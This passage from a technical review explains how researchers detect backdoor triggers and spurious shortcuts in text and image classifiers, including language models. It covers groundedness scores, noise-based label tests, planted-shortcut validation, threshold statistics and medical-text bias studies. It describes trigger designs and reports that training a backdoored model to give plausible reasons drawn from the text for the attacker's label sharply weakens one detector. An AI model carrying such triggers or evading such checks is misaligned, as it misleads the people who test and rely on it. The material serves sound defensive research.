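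### BBCaL: following the labels

BBCaL (Black-box Backdoor detection under the Causality Lens) doesn't need the classifier's probabilities or weights. Hu, Guan and colleagues developed it for image classifiers and published it in December 2024. The tester makes several copies of a picture, adds more random noise to each copy than to the one before, and records the position of the first copy whose label changes. Hu and colleagues used seven levels of noise. The labels in this table are invented.

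| Picture | Labels as the noise increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture of a cat | cat, cat, cat, dog, dog, frog, frog | Clean |
| Cat with a trigger that works on any picture | ship, ship, ship, ship, ship, ship, ship | Flagged |
| Cat with a trigger made for this picture only | ship, cat, cat, dog, dog, frog, frog | Flagged |

A clean picture keeps its label until the noise has hidden enough of the content. A trigger that works on any picture also works on a noisy one, so the label changes very late or not at all. Some attacks calculate a separate trigger for each picture. Even a little noise makes the picture different from the one the trigger was made for, so the label changes almost at once. BBCaL therefore flags labels that change unusually early or unusually late.

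Across nine attacks, BBCaL's average AUROC was 0.91 on one collection of images and 0.84 on two others. The original STRIP test for images averaged 0.75, 0.69 and 0.66, even though it uses probabilities. BBCaL's advantage was greatest for triggers made for individual images. On the first collection, it scored 0.95 against both such attacks, while STRIP scored 0.46 and 0.49. STRIP did better on a simple patch that was the same in every image, scoring 0.98 to BBCaL's 0.91.

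Applying this to text is not straightforward, because noise in an image can be arbitrarily faint, while the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character and most useful edits change a whole word. If the trigger is a rare word or a sentence, it should keep the label fixed as long as the edits miss it. If the trigger is a writing style, it would probably fade gradually along with the content, so the label might change at about the same point as it would for a clean text.

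### Checking a language model's reasons

Liu and Zou's test, published in August 2026, leaves the text unchanged. They ask a language-model classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer, then measure how much of the summary comes from the text. An attacker who trains a model to output a particular label may not have trained it to give a matching reason.

They call the score Groundedness Drift. For a text x with summary r, it is

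D(x) = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf).

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the text, ignoring stop words and a short list of words that could appear in any explanation. G_tfidf compares the summary with each clause of the text, using TF-IDF to give distinctive words more weight, and takes the best match. A match scores 0 if the summary and the clause share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. D is therefore close to 0 for a summary that draws on the text and close to 1 for one that doesn't.

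Suppose a note reads, "Crushing chest pain since six this morning, sweating." The classifier labels it "urgent" and summarises, "Crushing chest pain with sweating." All four content words are in the note, so D is 0. If the note also contains a trigger, the classifier might label it "routine" and summarise, "Stable patient attending planned follow-up." None of those words are in the note, so D is 1.

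The tester scores a set of clean texts and sets a separate threshold for each label the classifier predicts. To allow 5% false alarms, each threshold is the score that 95% of the clean texts with that label do not exceed. The test takes one query per text and needs no probabilities or weights, but it does not work on a system that returns only labels.

Liu and Zou tested the score on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which are small by current standards, with about seven billion weights each. They trained both models on five tasks: two sets of film reviews, questions sorted by type, toxic comments, and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They planted one of four triggers in each task by tampering with 10% of the training texts. The triggers were a rare word, a pair of rare words, the phrase "I watch this 3D movie", and a natural-sounding sentence about buying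 something in a shop with friends. The Qwen classifiers labeled 84% to 97% of clean texts correctly and gave the attacker's label to at least 98.7% of triggered ones.

Every combination of model, task and trigger had three training runs, each with 256 clean texts for calibration and another 200 clean and 300 triggered texts for testing. The main measure was residual attack success, the share of triggered texts that get the attacker's label and pass the test. It was 2% or less in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the test never flagged more than 3.7% of the clean texts.

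The other three combinations all involved AG News and Qwen. Residual attack success was 0.056 for the pair of rare words, 0.098 for the single rare word and 0.503 for the natural-sounding sentence. On Mistral, it was only 0.010 for the same sentence and task. Liu and Zou conclude that the weakness depends on the explanations a particular model produces. In one training run, they had Qwen write five different summaries of each text and averaged the scores. This reduced residual attack success to 0.237, but it required five queries per text and had a false alarm rate of 7%.

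These results are impressive for such a simple score, but part of the success may come from badly formatted answers, which automatically get a high score. If the trigger sometimes made the models output a label with no proper summary, the test would have caught a formatting failure instead of an unsupported reason. Liu and Zou count invalid quotes in a later experiment but do not give such a count for the summaries. The cause hardly matters for catching these particular attacks, but it does matter for predicting whether the score will work on other models.

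The score also compares words rather than meanings, so "SOB" in a note doesn't match "shortness of breath" in the summary. A classifier that often spells out abbreviations would have high scores on clean notes, which would raise the threshold, and more triggered notes would go undetected. None of the four attacks used a writing style as the trigger, so it's unclear how well the score would detect such a trigger.

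### How the other tests did

Liu and Zou ran ONION and BBCaL on the same texts but did not run RAP. They also tried Chain-of-Scrutiny, which Li and colleagues published in 2025. This method has a language model write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the final answer. A model can pass this check with reasoning that is consistent but has little to do with the text.

The table gives the residual attack success on Qwen, as a range over the five tasks.

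| Trigger | Groundedness Drift | ONION | BBCaL | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 0–0.098 | 0.057–0.677 | 0.993–1 | 0.423–0.998 |
| Pair of rare words | 0–0.056 | 0.261–0.822 | 0.994–1 | 0.532–0.994 |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | 0–0.014 | 0.733–0.998 | 0.993–1 | 0.982–1 |
| Natural-sounding sentence | 0–0.503 | 0.982–1 | 0.987–1 | 0.986–1 |

ONION's results follow the pattern that Yang and colleagues found on BERT. It stopped some of the attacks that used rare words, fewer of those that used the film phrase and almost none of those that used the natural-sounding sentence. Chain-of-Scrutiny let at least 88% of the attacks through in 36 of the 40 combinations of model, task and trigger. Using three other prompts to ask the models for their reasoning did little better, so asking for reasons is not enough by itself.

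BBCaL stopped no attacks on Qwen, where its residual attack success equalled the success rate before any test in all 20 combinations. Its false-alarm rate was also 0%, against the 5% that Liu and Zou allowed. Both results come from tied scores. Liu and Zou set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the clean scores and flagged only texts above it. For example, if the score counts how many of seven edited copies keep the label, and 10% of clean texts get the maximum of 7, then the cut-off is 7 and the test flags nothing, because no text can score higher. Flagging texts that score exactly 7 would raise the false-alarm rate to 10%, above the 5% limit.

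On these models, BBCaL often ranked clean texts as more suspicious than triggered ones, so a finer score would not have helped. On Qwen, its AUROC was below 0.5 in 15 of the 20 combinations. It was 0.075 for the film phrase on AG News and 0.068 for the natural-sounding sentence on one of the film-review collections. An AUROC of 0.075 means that a random triggered text looked more suspicious than a random clean one only 7.5% of the time.

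Reversing the score would turn 0.075 into 0.925, but it would worsen three of the four results on the question-sorting task, which were slightly above 0.5. A tester who has only clean texts also cannot tell which direction is right. The original method avoids this choice by flagging both very early and very late changes. Liu and Zou do not explain how they adapted it to text or turned its two-sided rule into a single score, so the reversed ranking may be partly due to the adaptation. The results are good evidence against using this version on text, but weaker evidence against the general idea.

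Tied scores also affected Chain-of-Scrutiny. On Mistral, it was good at ranking toxic comments that contained a pair of trigger words (AUROC 0.924), but it flagged nothing, so every attack got through. Residual attack success near 1 can mean either that a test's scores don't separate triggered texts from clean ones or that they are too coarse for the false-alarm budget, and the AUROC helps to distinguish these cases.

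### Probing the quoted evidence

A summary can draw on the text and still not justify the label. Liu and Zou therefore added a second test, called Unsupported Groundedness, for texts that pass the first. They ask the classifier for its label again, this time with up to two exact quotes from the text as evidence, and then have the same classifier label several pieces of the text:

- each quote alone;
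- all the quotes together, without the rest of the text;
- the text with the quotes removed;
- up to five parts of the text, such as the title, the first sentence and later groups of sentences.

The quotes should produce the label by themselves. If they don't, or if the label stays the same after they are removed, something else in the text may have produced it. An unchanged label is weaker evidence, because a long article about football is still about football without two of its sentences.

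The first of two scores uses the labels of the individual quotes. It is the share of quotes that get the most common label other than the original, minus the share that get the original label. If a triggered note is labeled "routine" but both quotes are labeled "urgent", the score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. If both quotes are labeled "routine", the score is −1.

The second score is the share of warning signs among the remaining pieces. Suppose the note has three parts and the classifier labels two of them "urgent", which gives two warnings. It also labels the quotes together "urgent", a third warning, and still labels the note without the quotes "routine", a fourth. The score is 4 out of 5, or 0.8. The tester compares both scores with those of clean texts that passed the first test, and uses whichever is more unusual. In one set of runs on AG News, the two tests together used about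 nine queries per clean text on average and at most 12.

The second test uses the suspect classifier to judge its own evidence, so a quote that contains the trigger can look like excellent evidence. The quote alone produces the attacker's label, and removing it from the text may change the label back. Using a separate model as the judge would avoid this problem, but the tester would have to run a second model and trust it.

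The first score works less well on models trained to give plausible reasons for the attacker's label, and the second test recovers only part of the loss. Liu and Zou therefore treat a flag as a reason for human review but do not take a pass as proof of safety.

The same caution applies to spurious features that nobody planted. A classifier that relies on "Seen in Clinic B" might label a note "urgent" and summarise it as "Seen in Clinic B with mild hay fever". Every content word is in the note, so the summary passes the first test. If the classifier also quotes the template phrase as its evidence, the summary may also pass the second test, but a clinician who reads the quote can see that the phrase is no reason for urgency. The tester can then run a removal test on that phrase.

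## Validating a test before relying on it

Any of these tests can flag a harmless text or pass a harmful one, and a tester needs to know how often that happens before acting on the results. Testers can't measure this with a classifier trained on ordinary texts, because nobody knows for certain which features it has learned. The standard solution is to train a classifier with a planted feature.

In the hospital, the tester could copy some of the training notes, add an invented line such as "Form 88 attached", and label every copy "urgent". After training a classifier on the old and new notes together, the tester adds the line to routine notes. If the predictions change to "urgent", the classifier uses the line, and a good test must detect it. The tester also trains another classifier on notes where the same line appears at random, regardless of urgency. If a test also flags the line for this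 second classifier, it is responding to unusual text, whether or not the classifier uses it.

### How well importance methods find a planted shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used this approach in a Google study, which Filippova and Ebert later summarised, to compare methods that rank the words in a text by importance. The pair "zeroa" and "onea" was one of three shortcuts they planted:

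- a single word that decides the label;
- a word that decides the label only if another special word is also in the text;
- two words whose order decides the label.

They planted each shortcut in film-review sentences of about 20 words, in full film reviews about ten times as long, and in Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. To make each new example, they picked an existing text at random, inserted the special words and set the label according to the rule. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted one of the words alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that a classifier had to learn the combination.

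They then confirmed that the classifiers used all three shortcuts. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7% on texts labelled by the rule, while those trained only on the original data scored 50%. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average. The special words therefore had to be the most important ones, so a good method should rank them first.

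Three of the four methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly. The simplest uses the length of the gradient as the word's importance. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and integrated gradients averages the gradients at many points between a blank text and the real one. All three require access to the classifier's weights, while the fourth method, LIME, only requires querying the classifier.

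The table gives each method's precision, the share of the shortcut's words that it ranked at the top (first place for one word, the first two places for a pair). Each range covers the three datasets and, in the two-word columns, both kinds of pair. Integrated gradients and LIME are each shown with one of their better settings.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
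|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was best everywhere. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one word of each pair. For one of the pairs in the toxic comments, a tester using it on the LSTM would have had to read an average of 26 words down the ranking to see both words. Gradient times input found all the single-word shortcuts on the LSTM but missed most of them on BERT. A method that works on one type of classifier may therefore fail on another. A test with a single planted word is also too easy to show which method will find a phrase.

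Implementation details also affected precision. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. One likely reason is that positive and negative numbers cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −4) has a length of 5 but an average of −0.5. For word order in long film reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 copies of each text to 0.70 with 1,000, and 3,000 copies added almost nothing. For testers who can only query the model, replacing words with a placeholder for unknown words worked better on average than deleting them.

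Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The precision figures cover only classifiers that use the shortcut, so they don't show how often a method would highlight the shortcut words in a classifier that ignores them.

### When the tester does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both situations on image classifiers. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network used the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. If the network then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the signal's class, they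 counted it as relying on the signal. In a "normal" network, fewer than 10% moved for any signal and any class.

They then produced heat maps highlighting the parts of each picture that supposedly mattered to the network, and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A similarity above about 0.75 counts as high. For hand X-rays with the hospital tag, four heat-map methods scored from 0.65 to 0.81 on networks that relied on the tag, and from 0.46 to 0.61 on networks that ignored it. For dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on those that ignored it. The maps highlighted the tag about equally well whether or not the network used it, so a tester would have learned very little from seeing the tag highlighted. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

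A tester who does not know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that the two kinds of network produced for such pictures, and concluded that the maps were not a reliable warning. The numbers are less clear-cut, since the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the two networks. But a tester normally has no clean network to compare with, and a difference alone doesn't show what is wrong.

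The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on such a signal.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
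| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who were both warned and given concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on something the tester has named, such as "hospital tag", so it resembles a removal test more than a heat map. Explanations may still help the tester list candidate features, but the tester needs to test each one by name before drawing a conclusion.

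*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work, proposing another way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown and arguing that some methods may detect such a signal. For text, *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) includes a useful check for false alarms. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise keywords and inserted an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into 95% of the test sentences from one class. The classifier could not have learned to associate the word with that class, so an explanation that credits "peach" is wrong.

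Some researchers evaluate explanations without planting anything. They measure faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, by removing the highest-ranked words or by keeping only those words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these measures are not equivalent. For example, a method might correctly rank the template phrase first in the note with two interchangeable cues for Clinic B. Removing the phrase leaves the probability of "urgent" at 0.93, because the telephone number is still there, so the ranking appears worthless. Keeping only the phrase also gives 0.93, which makes the same ranking appear perfect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

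### Four measures of error

A test can flag a clean text or miss a triggered one. If it flags 10 of 200 clean notes and passes 40 of 300 triggered ones, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is 13.3%.

Some of the missed notes may be harmless because the trigger didn't work on them, and residual attack success excludes those. If 28 of the 40 missed notes have the attacker's label, residual attack success is 28/300, or 9.3%. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments with spoken commands, the miss rate fell from 5.3% to 3.55% when they excluded triggered recordings that had failed to fool the classifier.

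These three measures depend on the threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on how the test ranks the texts. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing tests, but it gives equal weight to parts of the ranking the tester will never use. Two invented tests illustrate the problem. Test A scores 60% of triggered texts above every clean text and can't tell the rest from clean ones. Test B scores every triggered text above 90% of the clean texts and below the other 10%.

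| Test | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 38% | 32% |
| B | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |

Test B has the better AUROC but is useless to a hospital that can review only one clean note in 20.

In Liu and Zou's results, the test with the higher AUROC sometimes let more attacks through. On short film reviews with a rare-word trigger, ONION had an AUROC of 0.893 and Chain-of-Scrutiny had 0.788, but with a 5% limit on false alarms, residual attack success was 0.490 for ONION and 0.423 for Chain-of-Scrutiny. On toxic comments with the natural-sounding trigger sentence, a test that asked the model to reason step by step had an AUROC of 0.336, which is worse than chance, while ONION had 0.530. Yet residual attack success was 0.659 for the step-by-step test and 0.982 for ONION. These figures are averages over three training runs, and a single run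 in which the step-by-step test worked well could produce this pattern. A tester should therefore report each run separately, along with the actual false-alarm rate, since tied scores can leave a test such as BBCaL flagging nothing.

### How uncertain a threshold is

A threshold set for 5% false alarms will rarely produce exactly 5% on new texts. With 256 clean texts, the number that Liu and Zou used, the threshold is roughly the 13th most suspicious score. Another sample of 256 would have a different 13th score and so give a different threshold.

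*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the size of this effect for conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from ranked calibration scores in this way. If the calibration texts and the new texts are independent draws from the same source, and no scores are tied, the real false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution whose mean is the intended rate α and whose variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration texts. For α = 0.05 and n = 256, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/258), or about 1.4 percentage points. The real rate will be between about 2.7% and 8% for 95% of calibration sets.

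| Clean texts behind the threshold | Standard error at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 26 | 4.1 points |
| 64 | 2.7 points |
| 128 | 1.9 points |
| 256 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |

The usual guarantee for such methods holds only on average over many calibration sets, but a hospital has just one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate how often a single set leads to too many false alarms. With 256 texts, about one set in twelve gives an actual false-alarm rate above 7%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guideline.

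Using a separate threshold for each label increases the uncertainty, because each threshold depends on fewer texts. If the classifier labels 102 of the 256 clean notes "urgent" and 154 "routine", the standard errors are 2.1 and 1.7 points. The uncertainty is greater for rare labels. Liu and Zou switched to a shared threshold only when a label had fewer than four calibration texts. With five texts, even a threshold at the highest score would flag one in six new clean texts on average.

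Discarding calibration texts because their scores look odd can also raise the false-alarm rate. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) calibrate a detector that checks whole image classifiers for backdoors, using clean classifiers they trained themselves. They optionally discard the highest calibration scores, up to a share β of the total. With a very large calibration set, this raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from α to α + (1 − α)β, which is 24% for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Discarding a fifth of the scores raised the average share of backdoors caught from 77.2% to 88.9%, but on one of the three image collections it raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 25%.

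The tester should measure the false-alarm rate on clean texts that were not used to set the threshold. Liu and Zou did this for their own test, but for ONION and the other tests they compared it with, they set the threshold on the same clean texts they used to measure false alarms. This is reasonable for a comparison, but it means that ONION's false-alarm rate of exactly 5% results from how they set the threshold and does not predict its rate on new texts.

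A test that catches all 300 triggered texts could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. If all 300 texts contain the same trigger and come from the same classifier, the result measures only how well the test catches that trigger. Estimating how well it would catch other triggers requires more classifiers with different planted triggers, rather than more texts for the first classifier.

### How many flags are right

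Even a test with low error rates can produce mostly false flags if the feature is rare. With the opposite-label refinement, STRIP-ViTA missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews at a false-alarm rate of 3%. If π is the share of texts with the feature, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the share of flags that are right is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The table applies this to a million texts.

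| Texts with the feature | Correctly flagged | Clean texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,795 | 29,700 | 25% |

If a hospital receives 1,000 notes a day and one in 10,000 contains a trigger, it would get about 30 false flags a day and one triggered note every ten days. Reviewers would probably stop reading the flagged notes carefully long before they found a triggered note.

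Lowering the miss rate can't fix this, because the test already catches nearly every triggered text. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% helps more, even though it raises the miss rate on film reviews to 7.1%. About 0.9% of flags would then be correct for the rare trigger, and 48% for the feature that appears in one text in 100.

The 25% figure is probably too optimistic for an ordinary spurious feature. It holds only if the test catches such a feature as reliably as it catches a planted trigger, which was strong enough to override everything else in the review. A feature that occurs in one text in 100 will also appear in two or three of the 256 calibration texts, which can shift the threshold and make the feature harder to detect.

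The tester can learn more from the flagged texts by examining them together. If a trigger word occurs in 98 of the 30,095 flagged texts and in only 2 of the other 969,905, comparing word counts between the two groups will bring it to the top of a list. This works only if an attacker uses the same trigger many times, but it takes almost no effort.

### What planted features prove

Planting a feature gives the tester a known answer, but it usually makes the problem easier than it is in practice. The special words in the Google study occurred nowhere in the original data, and the rule held in every text that contained the full shortcut. The Clinic B phrase, by contrast, consists of ordinary words, 10% of the notes that contain it are routine, and many of the urgent ones also describe serious symptoms. A failure on a planted feature is more informative than a success, because a test that can't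 find a nonsense word that decides the label is unlikely to find a phrase that adds only 0.1 to a probability.

Researchers also tend to select strong attacks. Gao and colleagues made sure their triggers worked on more than 95% of inputs, and Xiang and colleagues generated new attacks until each one worked at least 90% of the time. STRIP-ViTA missed no triggered pictures on the image classifiers in which Gao and colleagues had planted the triggers themselves. It missed 7.3% of triggered pictures, at a false-alarm rate of 3%, on a classifier in which another group had planted a trigger that worked on 97.4% of pictures. The trigger and the network also differed from those Gao and colleagues had used, so the weaker attack may not be the only reason for the misses.

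Most planted attacks also don't try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the test can train against it. When Liu and Zou trained Qwen to give the attacker's label along with reasons drawn from the text, the AUROC of Groundedness Drift on news articles fell from 0.749–0.994 to 0.365–0.565.

Ravuru and Srivastava avoided planting and checked whether their procedure rediscovered biases that earlier researchers had documented, such as the one towards negation words. Those features are realistic, but nobody has a complete list of what BERT learned from the same data, so it is hard to say what the procedure missed. Planted features remain the better way to estimate a miss rate, and a few changes make them more realistic:

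- Weaken the association. The tester can plant "Form 88 attached" so that 90%, 75% or 60% of the notes with it are urgent, and find out where the test stops working. A weak feature won't flip many labels, so the tester has to confirm that the classifier uses it by adding the line to the same notes and comparing the shifts in probability with those of a classifier trained on the line at random.
- Plant several features at once, including two that can replace each other, like the phrase and the telephone number.
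- Keep some types of feature out of the development work. If the tester chose the settings using inserted words, the final check should use something else, such as layout, length or writing style.
- Use texts from another site. A threshold set on one hospital's notes may flag far more clean notes at another, and noisy text may need a threshold of its own.

It also helps if a colleague plants the features and keeps them secret until the tester has reported the results. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, even people who knew something might be wrong mostly failed to reject the faulty classifiers. A tester who planted the features would know far more than those people did.

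## Spurious features and triggers found in medical text classifiers

Perturbation tests on medical text have found models whose outputs change with a patient's gender, the subject of a research article, or the family's opinion of a patient's symptoms. Nobody planted these features, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how each study edited the text.

### Gender and diagnosis

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, used LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to decide from a discharge summary whether a patient had a given disease. The summaries came from the i2b2 2008 Obesity Challenge, which has labels for 16 diseases and 243 to 598 summaries for each. The prompt contained the summary, a sentence stating the patient's gender, and a request to answer "Yes", "No" or "Questionable". The researchers ran every summary once with each gender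 and counted how often the answer changed. The table shows the results for six of the diseases.

| Disease | Summaries | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| Depression | 582 | 29.6% |
| Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

Across all 16 diseases, 25.1% of the answers changed. Sakib and colleagues count every change as an error because they chose diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Some of these diseases are more common in one sex, which could justify some of the changes, but it does not explain the ranking. Gout, which is much more common in men, had the lowest rate of changed answers, and the highest was for hypertension, which affects both sexes about equally.

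The paper's abstract describes swapping a gender word in the notes, but the researchers changed only the sentence in the prompt. Discharge summaries often state the patient's sex, so one of the two prompts probably contradicted many of them, and the model may have reacted partly to the contradiction. Sakib and colleagues do not report a control edit, such as changing the patient's home town in the same sentence. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 25.1% is due to gender and how much to the model's general sensitivity to small edits.

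The researchers' correction method provides some indirect evidence on whether the gender word caused the model's errors. They call an error gender-dependent if the model answers correctly when the prompt gives the other gender. The method fixed 19.8% of the gender-dependent errors, 4.9% of the others and 17.7% of all errors, which implies that about 86% of the errors were gender-dependent. Either the gender word caused most of the errors, or the model's output was so close to the decision threshold on these summaries that any small change would have changed its answer. In the second case, a small push towards the correct answer should fix gender-dependent errors more easily than others. The researchers tried this, and it fixed both kinds at nearly the same rate, about 14%. This favours the first explanation, though a control edit would have been a more direct test.

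The correction method, Trajectory-Guided Steering, requires the model's weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the method uses a technique called the logit lens to estimate how far "Yes" is ahead of "No" at each layer. It compares this margin at the last layer with the margin at an early layer, just before the model's uncertainty first drops sharply.

- If both layers favour the same answer and the lead has grown by more than a set amount (0.5 here), the method pushes the output towards that answer.
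- If both layers favour "Yes" but the lead has not grown that much, it pushes the output towards "No".
- Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

The size of the adjustment depends on the early margin. Suppose "Yes" leads by 0.8 at the early layer and by 0.5 at the last. Because the lead has shrunk, the method subtracts the early margin from the final one, which gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the answer becomes "No".

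The method never uses the gender word, yet it reduced the share of answers that changed with the gender in the prompt from 25.1% to 21.5%. For hypertension, the share fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, but for two other diseases it rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The method turned only 1.3% of the correct answers wrong, whereas telling the model to rely strictly on documented clinical findings made more answers wrong than it corrected.

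Sakib and colleagues also ran a removal test on the Social History Annotation Corpus, where the model had to decide whether a note recorded drug use. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the predictions, or 16.8% after the correction. Doctors often record all three habits in one sentence, such as "denies alcohol, tobacco and drug use", so a careless deletion could also damage the evidence about drugs. All these experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

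### Topic words and study designs

Medical librarians label research articles by the kind of study they report, such as a randomised controlled trial or a case report. The label should depend on the method, not on the disease or drug studied. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that assigns 61 such labels. It was trained on 116,368 articles and tested on another 33,205.

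The researchers used the program MetaMap to find terms for diseases, drugs, parts of the body, genes, places and bodily functions. They replaced each term with a different one of the same type from a large medical vocabulary. In a sentence about case-control studies, for instance, they changed "colorectal cancer" to a form of bladder cancer but kept the type of study the same. In the most severe test, they replaced every term they found and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random.

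This removed 25.41% of the labels that the classifier had correctly assigned to the original articles. Its micro-F1, which combines precision and recall calculated over all labels pooled together, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. Recall, the share of correct labels that the classifier assigns, fell by 0.145. Precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, fell by only 0.028, so the classifier mostly dropped correct labels and seldom added wrong ones.

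These figures mix the effect of the topic with that of the random edits. To separate them better, the researchers also made a milder edit, replacing terms with synonyms. This works much like a control because it changes the wording but keeps the topic. F1 fell less than when they inserted different diseases or drugs, so the classifier seems to use the topic itself.

Ming and colleagues then tried two ways of training the classifier to rely less on topics. Masking replaces the topic terms in half of the training articles with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical". Adversarial training adds a second classifier, which tries to predict the article's topic from the first classifier's internal representation. Training adjusts that representation to make the topic harder to predict while keeping the study type easy to predict.

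| Training | F1, original articles | F1, after severe edits | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.55% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.31% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% |

Masking produced nearly all of the improvement under the severe edits. Adversarial training alone hardly helped on those edits, although it slightly raised F1 on the original articles and corrected some individual mistakes. For example, one article about anaesthetics in eye surgery described a "prospective randomized study", but the ordinary classifier gave "randomised controlled trial" a probability of only 0.452. Adversarial training raised it to 0.696.

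Suppressing topics also removed useful evidence. For example, the ordinary classifier correctly labelled an article about a randomised trial in pigs as a veterinary trial, with a probability of 0.559. The version with both kinds of training gave that label a probability of 0.495 and missed it, because adversarial training had treated animals as a topic to ignore. Ming and colleagues point out that a phrase like "a 45-year-old man" is good evidence of a case report, since it suggests a single patient. Masking the terms in every training article instead of half of them lowered F1 on both the original and the edited articles, so some of the masked terms must have been informative.

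### Metamorphic testing of diagnosis coding

Hospitals label each patient's diagnoses with standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing and statistics. Some use software to suggest the codes from the patient's notes. *Metamorphic Testing for Robustness and Fairness Evaluation of LLM-based Automated ICD Coding* (2025), published in the journal Smart Health, applies metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, to such software.

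Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs for two or more related inputs, whereas an ordinary software test compares an output with a known correct answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe the core of the method as the metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs should be related. A removal test is a metamorphic test whose relation is that the output stays the same. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool for testing language models in this way. The tool needs no labelled inputs because it compares outputs with each other. Avoiding labels is useful in hospitals, where expert coders are expensive.

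According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the relations in the ICD study imitate common mistakes in clinical notes, such as typos and missing acronyms. Whether the codes should stay the same after such a change depends on the note. If a note contains "HTN", the usual abbreviation for hypertension, and also mentions high blood pressure, removing "HTN" should leave the codes unchanged. If "HTN" is the only mention of the condition, removing it removes the evidence for the code, and the program should drop the code. Fairness tests have the same problem, since changing the patient's sex should not affect the code for pneumonia but may well affect the code for a complication of pregnancy.

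As with other invariance tests, a program can pass this one and still be wrong. If it misses diabetes in the same 30 of 100 notes before and after the edit, finding those errors requires labelled notes.

### Sixteen versions of each patient

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history, the other with laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings added. They then varied four features of these 60 vignettes:

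- whether the message described the patient as Black;
- whether the patient was a man or a woman;
- whether family or friends played down the symptoms, which the researchers call anchoring;
- whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance, transport or work.

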